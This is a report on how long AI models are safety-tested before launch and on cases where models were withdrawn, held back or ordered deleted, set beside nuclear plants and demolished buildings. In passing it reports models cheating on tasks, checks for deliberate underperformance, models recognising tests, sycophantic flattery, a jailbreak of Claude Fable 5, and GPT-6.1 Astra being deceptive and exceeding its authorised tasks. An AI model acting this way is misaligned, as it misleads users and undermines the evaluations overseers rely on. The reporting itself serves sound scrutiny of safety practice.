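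The collection ends with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and there seems to be no comparable one for the months since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, and its card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, both cover what the company calls pre-deployment evaluations. That term means the tests took place before launch, but it doesn't specify how long they lasted. The content of the tests also keeps changing. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic added a new set of long conversations about elections. The table therefore covers practice only up to April, and testing windows may have become longer or shorter since then.

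### From months to days, and partly back

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and people involved described the newer tests as less thorough. Sources said that OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model to bring out dangerous abilities, only on older, weaker models. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

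Some testers had more than a few days. METR had three weeks with o3, although it described this as "only three weeks". The comparison with GPT-4 probably also exaggerates how much testing was lost, because by 2025 testers could reuse many tests that did not exist in 2022.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that OpenAI had given outside testers of GPT-5 much more access than usual and that this had made the evaluation more meaningful, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR could use another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that this review found many cases of cheating but also helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Information like this may well be more useful than another week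 of sending the model questions.

But three weeks did not become the norm. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had 8 days with GPT-5.5. These cases are hard to compare because METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only a small step beyond GPT-5, and SecureBio runs different tests. The two Claude Opus models are easier to compare because the UK institute tested both for sabotage of AI safety research. It had 8 days (around six working days) with the first and three working days with the second, about half as long. It could presumably reuse some of its work the second time, which would make the cut less serious than it looks.

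### Launches that drew complaints

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, report no explanation from the company. The safety review might have been unfinished at launch, or finished but not yet published.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025. Replying to complaints, it told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model internally before release. It published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the delay and the missing results suggested that Google had not finished testing, or that it might now be holding back results until all its users had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released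 safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied breaking its public commitments and promised a fuller report with the final version.

If Google's account is accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro is mainly a case of an unpublished review, though the company did not claim to have finished every test or say whether British or American government testers had seen the model. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, records that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the danger level itself. Because the review was published late, people had been using the model for at least three weeks before they could read about this result.

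xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any report and did not answer questions about it from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The Future of Life Institute links to a Grok 4 card dated 20 August, more than a month after the launch, with results on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception. Grok 4 is therefore probably another unpublished review.

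Before releasing Grok 4, xAI either missed or accepted some strange behaviour. After the launch, xAI found that the model sometimes searched for what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion. When they asked for its surname, the model picked up an internet joke and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then changed the model's instructions. Neither problem sounds hard to find before release.

OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, because it was "not a frontier model" and the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks below the level that would have blocked its release. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI skipped a full review of GPT-4.1 or did one and didn't publish it.

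OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, has no results for Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first objected that Pro had no public safety evaluation, although it was probably the best model in the world for some dangerous tasks. They then corrected themselves, because Pro is probably the same model with extra computation, which lets it attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer.

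OpenAI didn't reply directly. A commenter on the article suggested that the company considers Pro safe if the underlying model is safe. That would be reasonable if the original tests accounted for the extra computation. But OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology, because extra computation can raise scores and GPT-5 was already near a danger threshold. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

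None of these companies said that it had launched a model on condition that evidence would follow, which is how the FDA grants accelerated approval. Anthropic came closer with Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by any model more capable than Opus 4.5, but it launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without the report and published it on 10 February. Anthropic had written in the launch card that the report was already prepared, so only its publication was delayed. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside check, came out in March, when customers had been using the model for weeks.

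These disputes all concern American companies that people expect to publish something. Less is on record for some Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no biological or chemical risk evaluations for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. METR's *Evaluation reports* include tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR runs such tests only after release.

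### What the windows leave out

Developers and testers choose which windows to disclose. Many models had outside tests of unknown length, as miclchen points out, so the windows in the table may not be typical. The length of a window also doesn't show how much of it was spent testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it trying to get dangerous help from the model.

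The developer often controls what testers can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts with testers, which make results from unreleased models confidential and require written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews testers' work for confidentiality and accuracy. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such reviews could hide complaints about short testing periods, but at least some criticism is published, including METR's remark about "only three weeks".

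Testers may also see a different version from the one customers get. The UK institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the final one refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* warned that the public version's scores might differ slightly from those it reported. Starting tests earlier, such as 20 business days before launch, doesn't necessarily help, because the developer then has longer to change the model after testers receive it.

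The record is even less complete for tests inside the company, which outsiders know about mainly from the company itself. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4.6 throughout its training, so the three days that the UK institute had were a small part of the total. Anthropic was unusually frank about its own testing in the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports that staff used the model itself to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could interfere with its own evaluation this way, though it found no sign that Opus 4.6 had such intentions.

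The time allowed for a test can also affect its results. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists used Claude to help them write instructions for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. A group using Claude Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6 errors, while a later group using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. The newer model therefore looked slightly less dangerous, but Anthropic noted that the shorter time might explain some of the difference.

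Spending longer on the same tests does little to answer some questions about a model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026) that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic's ability to maintain its formal testing.

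Rare behaviour is hard to catch in any short test. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. Anthropic's main automated audit ran about 2,400 conversations with each model, so the chance of the behaviour appearing at least once would be about 21% (1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰). A million real conversations would contain about 100 cases. The audit's chance is probably higher than 21% because it tries to provoke bad behaviour, but testers can't run nearly as many conversations as customers will.

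Models can also notice that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK institute has models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, then checks whether they sabotage the work and whether they can tell that the setting is artificial. The institute found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of conversations, compared with 11.0% for the older Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may therefore understate how well it can recognise a test.

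Lack of time was part of the reason that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before launch. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think the results meant much. Better experiments would have taken significant time. Apollo and Anthropic agreed that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model.

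### Unfinished or only unpublished?

In one documented case, Apollo's outside evaluation reached no conclusion before release. Outside experts also tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although OpenAI released it on 13 May. Some of the later testing may have concerned features that were not yet public, such as the new voice mode, so these dates don't prove that OpenAI released anything before its tests were complete.

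The evidence of unfinished testing is weaker for the launches that drew the most complaints. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and xAI's adviser said the company had tested Grok 4, though he did not say when. Nobody outside the companies can check either statement. Bankston's suspicion about Google was reasonable, but a report with little detail is poor evidence that a company did little testing, because it may have left results out for commercial or security reasons. Several reports were late or missing, but we don't know whether any of these companies launched before finishing the tests it had planned.

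Some outside tests finished only days before launch. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before OpenAI released it and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that launch. The UK institute's 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before Anthropic released the model. A company can still postpone a launch or fix a simple problem at that point, but it has presumably already planned the release and told its partners. Breyer worried about this kind of commitment at Sears Island.

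## AI models withdrawn, held back or ordered deleted

In the factory example, withdrawing a hosted AI model made sense while it was new and few people depended on it. Withdrawing an open-weight model achieved little because copies survived. Too few real withdrawals are on record to prove either prediction, but some are documented well enough to show what worried the people in charge.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline after three days

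On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find some ways past the safeguards, known as jailbreaks.

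Fable 5 had been through safety testing before launch, and new evidence emerged afterwards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch attacks on the safeguards by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials had known about the launch and had not objected. The source in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that officials had approved it.

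The new evidence came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive warned the treasury secretary that Amazon researchers could jailbreak the new models. At least five other companies also called officials. Axios reported that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. But a source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat.

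At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls that barred it from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter, whereas the Irish authorities took more than thirteen years to get from the first judgment on Derrybrien to a refusal.

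### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use a hosted model remotely and nobody exports the model.

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official also complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility, but it doubted that any developer could prevent all jailbreaks.

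Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

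Whether suspending a model is worthwhile depends heavily on whether attackers could use other models instead. Suppose three weeks of access to Fable is worth 5 units to its users and a serious attack would do 120 units of harm. If suspending Fable would prevent the attack, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 4% (5 ÷ 120). But if attackers could do 95% of the harm with other models, suspension would prevent only 6 units of harm, and the chance would have to be above about 83% (5 ÷ 6).

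However, Anthropic's tests showed only what this one technique unlocked. Officials who had just learned of a gap in the safeguards could reasonably fear a wider one, since the underlying model was Mythos. Suspending a hosted model can also be reversed after an investigation, unlike demolishing a factory. These are good reasons for a suspension of a few days, but weaker reasons for one of almost three weeks.

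### What brought Fable back

At first the administration wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier. A US official told Axios that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more, and one agency after another approved them.

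On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four commitments as well:

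- to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The first is probably the most useful, because it gives the government more time to find problems before launch, when nobody yet depends on the model. It expands testing that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. Lutnick also kept the right to tighten the controls again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

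It is unclear how much the new safeguards influenced the decision. The government relented only after its agencies approved them, which suggests they mattered. But they fell far short of the original demand, and Anthropic says the government's testers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Politics probably mattered too. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some in the industry saw the June order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), though Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude by Anthropic might be enough if perfect safeguards were impossible. By late June an official was praising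 the company for working "positively" with the government.

There is less evidence that customers' losses changed the government's mind. The executives had written on 14 June, and the controls stayed in place for another 16 days. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick justified the partial return by citing the safeguards and the progress made with Anthropic. He did not give customers' losses as a reason. The best guess is that the new safeguards gave officials a reason to relent and that better relations made them willing to.

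### Who was under pressure

Anthropic didn't offer the sunk cost of training Fable as a reason to restore the model. It did write that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is the number of people who could have used Fable. Few of them can have come to depend on it, because it had been out for only three days.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen halfway through a task, and that companies rushed to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. They could switch quickly, which suggests that most of the loss was inconvenience. Security teams may have lost more, since some were using Mythos to find flaws in their systems before attackers did.

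The cost of the removal put more pressure on Anthropic than on the government. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Semafor pointed out that this is hard to do while a key product is off the market. Anthropic's prospectus listed the suspension as an example of what could hurt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The article mentions no estimate of the revenue lost in June.

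In the factory example, the regulator gives way because it counts the cost of removal as a loss to society. Here the government could wait without losing much, while every week offline made Anthropic more eager to settle. A regulator that loses little by removing a product therefore has real bargaining power, but it can also easily act on weak evidence or for the wrong reasons.

### A GPT-4o update reversed within days

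In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, without a government order. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this and other changes probably weakened the part of the scoring that had kept sycophancy under control.

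The update did well in automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial measured whether people liked the model, which is a poor way to detect flattery, so its results were not a good reason to go ahead. The trial may have made the decision worse by giving OpenAI a reason to overrule the testers.

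By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI abandoned the update even though it could not recover the money spent on it. Users lost very little, because they had had only a few days to get used to the update and the version they already knew was ready to replace it.

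OpenAI also had good reason to act because the people the update might harm were its customers, who could complain or leave. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems like sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they were hard to measure.

### When users wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

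By then GPT-4o had been in use for almost 15 months. OpenAI (2026) later said that some customers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Others had become attached to its manner, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as people-pleasing. Both are kinds of reliance unrelated to what GPT-4o cost to train. The second is awkward because people wanted the model back partly for a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had removed in April.

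OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people relied on it. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage is based on all users, the total includes many people who could not choose the model. Even at 0.1%, 100,000 of every 100 million daily users would be choosing GPT-4o.

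Some users were furious again, TechRadar reported, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. The extra six months had let most people move to newer models, and software companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. A company can therefore reduce users' reliance on a model before withdrawing it, but it might not have six months to do so if the model were dangerous. OpenAI's reason for removing GPT-4o in August was not a failed safety test.

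### Held back before launch

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

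OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had already paid to train it. No customers relied on the model yet, so this was much easier than withdrawing a model already in use. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have known that the gap would be short. The decision would have been harder for a company with nothing else to sell.

The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during the Fable dispute, so the company could begin only a limited preview on 26 June. Axios reported OpenAI's complaint that such controls keep the best tools from the people who need them. Unlike Fable's users, who had lost a model they were already using, those people were still hoping to get GPT-5.6.

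Holding back a model doesn't remove every danger. In July 2026, models still in internal testing caused a security breach outside the company testing them.

### Copies that stayed in circulation

A team at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took them down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required toxicity test, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text. By then other people had downloaded the model, and they put copies back online. 404 Media reported that the copies were soon spreading widely.

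WizardLM-2 is the clearest known case of a developer withdrawing a model because its safety review was unfinished. Microsoft acted quickly, before many people can have relied on the model, but it couldn't recover the copies already made. It did not announce any finding of harm. The missing test might have shown that WizardLM-2 was no worse than other models, in which case the copies did little damage.

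The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been available for much longer. Runway published it in October 2022 and removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, without a public explanation. Eight months before the removal, a Stanford researcher had urged people to stop distributing versions that lacked added safety measures. The model's training data came from a collection that included images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to make more. Some software that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until users pointed it to another copy on Hugging Face.

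In November 2022, Meta put online a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for writing about science. It closed the demonstration after three days, when scientists showed that the model produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. This ended casual use, but Meta left the weights available to researchers and could not have recalled copies that had already been downloaded.

Taking down an official copy may still do some good, because people without technical skills may not look for another copy and companies may avoid a model its developer has disowned. The factory example is based on the assumption that 90% of the harm remains after withdrawal, but nobody seems to have measured the real share.

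### Ordering a model deleted

Deleting an AI model is the closest equivalent to demolition, because the developer must then train another one to replace it. Anthropic kept Fable's weights while the model was offline, so it could restore it in a day.

The original training cost can't be recovered, so it doesn't count against deletion, but the cost of a replacement does. If a model cost $100 million to train and a lawful replacement would cost $80 million, only the $80 million counts, along with whatever users lose while they wait. The American judge who let the power line in Virginia stand made a similar point about taking down towers that the utility might later have to rebuild.

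The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has required deletion in several settlements.

- Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the commission required it to delete the models and algorithms it had built with them.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected information from children as young as eight through a healthy-eating app, without their parents' permission. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.
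- Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2023 the commission banned it from using such systems for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any models built from them.

These orders show that a regulator can have a model destroyed, but removing these models caused little disruption. Everalbum had closed its app in 2020 and said that its newer facial recognition no longer used the photos. Rite Aid had stopped using its system about three years before the order. The WW settlement did not close the app. None of these models had nearly as many users as a popular chatbot, so we can't tell from the orders whether the commission would have one of those deleted.

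European regulators can order deletion too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, addressed models trained on unlawfully obtained personal data in its Opinion 28/2024. An authority may fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase the part it obtained unlawfully. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. But any order must be proportionate, so a developer can argue that too many people depend on its model for it to be deleted.

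The opinion also makes an exception for models that developers have made anonymous, so that nobody can extract personal data from them. Running such a model no longer falls under EU data protection law, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use, although the authority can still punish the violation. This is sensible if the only harm was to privacy and it has ended. But a developer that expects to anonymize its model has less reason to obtain the data lawfully.

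### Copyright cases: the data or the model

American copyright law allows courts to order infringing copies destroyed, and the New York Times asked for models to be destroyed when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. In the largest settlement of 2025, however, the developer destroyed data but kept its models.

Authors sued Anthropic over millions of books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but its Claude models stayed on sale.

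The judge had found the training itself lawful, so there was little basis for destroying the models, even if keeping them might look like another case of approval after the fact. The payment was also substantial, but it was less than 0.2% of Anthropic's valuation the following May. That comparison doesn't measure what Anthropic gained from the pirated books, but it suggests that a fast-growing company can afford to settle later for what it did when it was small.

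Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether an AI model contains copies of the works used to train it. The High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A court in Munich decided that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics of nine German songs, because they had memorised them and could reproduce them. It told OpenAI to stop but did not order it to delete the models. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, it will be easier to ask for models to be destroyed, though judges will still have to consider what users would lose.

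The closest case to a withdrawal came from a business deal. The music-generation company Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and agreed to retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones in 2026. Because the replacements launch first, customers always have a model to use, and most of the cost of removal is training the new models.

### How well the two predictions did

| Withdrawn | Time in public use | What happened |
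|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (open) | About a day | Copies kept circulating |
| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | 3 days | Returned after almost three weeks |
| Galactica demonstration (hosted) | 3 days | Stayed closed, weights still available |
| GPT-4o update (hosted) | About 4 days | Previous version restored |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | Almost 15 months | Returned within a day, retired six months later |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (open) | 22 months | Copies kept circulating |

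The hosted cases fit the first prediction well. The three models or versions that people had used for less than a week came down quickly over safety or quality concerns, and the one they had used for more than a year came back because of its users. But these are the cases that made the news. A proper test would also count the hosted models that stayed up after somebody found a serious problem, and nobody seems to keep a list of those.

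The prediction also left out the possibility of repairing a model instead of withdrawing it. When xAI found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before giving an opinion, it changed the model's instructions and kept it running. Anthropic restored Fable by adding a classifier. A developer that can correct a hosted model in a few hours may be right not to withdraw it, if the correction works. Long-used models may therefore stay available partly because developers can repair them, not only because people rely on them.

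The theory also predicted that a company would keep a harmful model running if the harm fell mostly on other people. OpenAI reversed an update that was bad for its own users, while Anthropic declined to withdraw a model whose misuse would mainly have hurt the victims of hackers. Both decisions fit the prediction, but they aren't strong evidence for it, because Anthropic also had good reasons to think the jailbreak was harmless. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which a developer agreed that the danger was real and would fall on outsiders.

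As predicted, copies of the open-weight models survived both withdrawals in the table. One of those withdrawals came after a single day, so acting quickly doesn't solve the problem. The prediction that developers seldom withdraw such models remains untested because nobody has counted. The theory also implied that developers who take the harm seriously would test open models more carefully than hosted ones. Microsoft's rules did require a test before release, but the team that published WizardLM-2 forgot it.

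## Projects refused after they were built, and the rules that made refusal possible

AI models were easiest to withdraw when few people relied on them, and the same seems true of buildings and power stations. Two finished nuclear plants, one on Long Island and one in Austria, were refused before they sold any electricity. Nobody had moved into the twin towers near Delhi that India's Supreme Court ordered a developer to demolish. The Maradu flats in southern India are the exception, because families already lived there.

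### Shoreham

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, east of New York City, for at most $75 million. It started building in 1973 and eventually spent $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996).

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a reactor may run. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it also required an evacuation plan prepared with state and local governments, which gave those governments a way to object. In 1983 Suffolk County's legislators voted 15–1 that the county could not be safely evacuated, since the only way off Long Island by road was through New York City. Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any plan LILCO put forward.

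LILCO carried on, and in 1985 it got a federal licence to test the plant at up to 5% of capacity. Its managers thought that a full licence was likely and that waiting would add to the cost. The tests made the reactor radioactive. Largely because of them, decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and getting rid of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. The tests made the plant harder to remove, though there is no sign that LILCO intended this.

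The county and the state never had a veto. Federal officials approved LILCO's own evacuation plan, and the NRC granted a full licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to give up the plant. The company was close to bankruptcy and needed higher electricity prices, which New York controlled, more than it needed the plant. It promised never to run Shoreham and to hand it to a new public body, the Long Island Power Authority. In return, the state allowed a series of price rises of 4% to 5% a year.

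Customers bore most of the loss. State regulators had blamed $1.4 billion of the cost on bad management and made shareholders absorb it, leaving $4.2 billion for customers. In 1994 Shoreham added $424 to the average household's electricity bills, almost a third of the total. Customers got some money back when LILCO settled a lawsuit accusing it of lying to get higher prices. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) gives the terms as $390 million in price cuts over ten years and $10 million for former customers, together less than a tenth of the $4.2 billion.

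Suffolk County customers are still paying for the settlement of a dispute over the Shoreham plant's property taxes. The Long Island Power Authority's *Statement of Shoreham Property Tax (SPT) Settlement Factors (Surcharge Factors)* (2025) sets a surcharge of 2.2248% on their 2026 bills, or about $51.3 million in total, to repay the bonds that funded the settlement. Customers in neighbouring Nassau County do not pay the surcharge.

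But the $5.6 billion had already been spent, so it was not a cost of refusal. Because of the refusal, Long Island lost the plant's electricity, though it saved the expense of producing it, and had to pay to dismantle the plant sooner. More fossil fuel was also burned, which one writer estimated added three million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Whether refusal was worth it depends mainly on how likely a serious accident was, which people still disagree about.

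### Zwentendorf

Austria's first nuclear plant, on the Danube near Vienna, was finished in 1976. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, facing protests, let voters decide whether to start it. On 5 November 1978 they voted against it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes.

Heinz Stockinger, who campaigned against the plant, recalls in PLAGE's *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the strongest argument for starting it was "We can't waste all that money!" That argument is an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, but voters only narrowly rejected the plant. Kreisky may have tipped the result by saying he would resign if he lost, though he stayed on after losing. The main opposition party favoured nuclear power, but some of its supporters presumably voted against the plant to get rid of him.

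In December parliament banned building new nuclear plants and starting existing ones. The owners kept Zwentendorf ready to run for seven more years in case politicians changed their minds, and by 1985 the plant had cost about €1 billion. According to a later decision on JUSLINE, a regional court ruled in 1984 that the state owed the owners compensation, and the government appealed. The owners were publicly owned power companies, so the public would have borne most of the loss either way. More than 200 nuclear technicians lost the jobs they had trained for. A coal and gas plant was built nearby.

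Removal was much cheaper than at Shoreham because the reactor never ran and never became radioactive. The building's current owner rents it out for training and gives tours.

### The Maradu flats and the Supertech towers

In 2006 the local council at Maradu, in Kerala, gave builders permits for waterside blocks of flats without the approval that India's coastal rules required. The council tried to revoke the permits the next year, but the builders persuaded the Kerala High Court to suspend its notices, and they finished the buildings while the case went on. In May 2019 the Supreme Court of India ordered the buildings demolished. Residents argued that a newer coastal map would have allowed the flats, but the court kept its order in place. Crews demolished four complexes with about 340 flats on 11 and 12 January 2020.

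The court ordered the state to pay each owner an initial ₹2.5 million and recover the money from the builders and anyone else responsible. Many owners had paid far more than that for their flats. The demolition contracts came to about ₹23 million, less than the initial payments for ten flats, so nearly all the cost of removing the buildings was the value of the homes lost.

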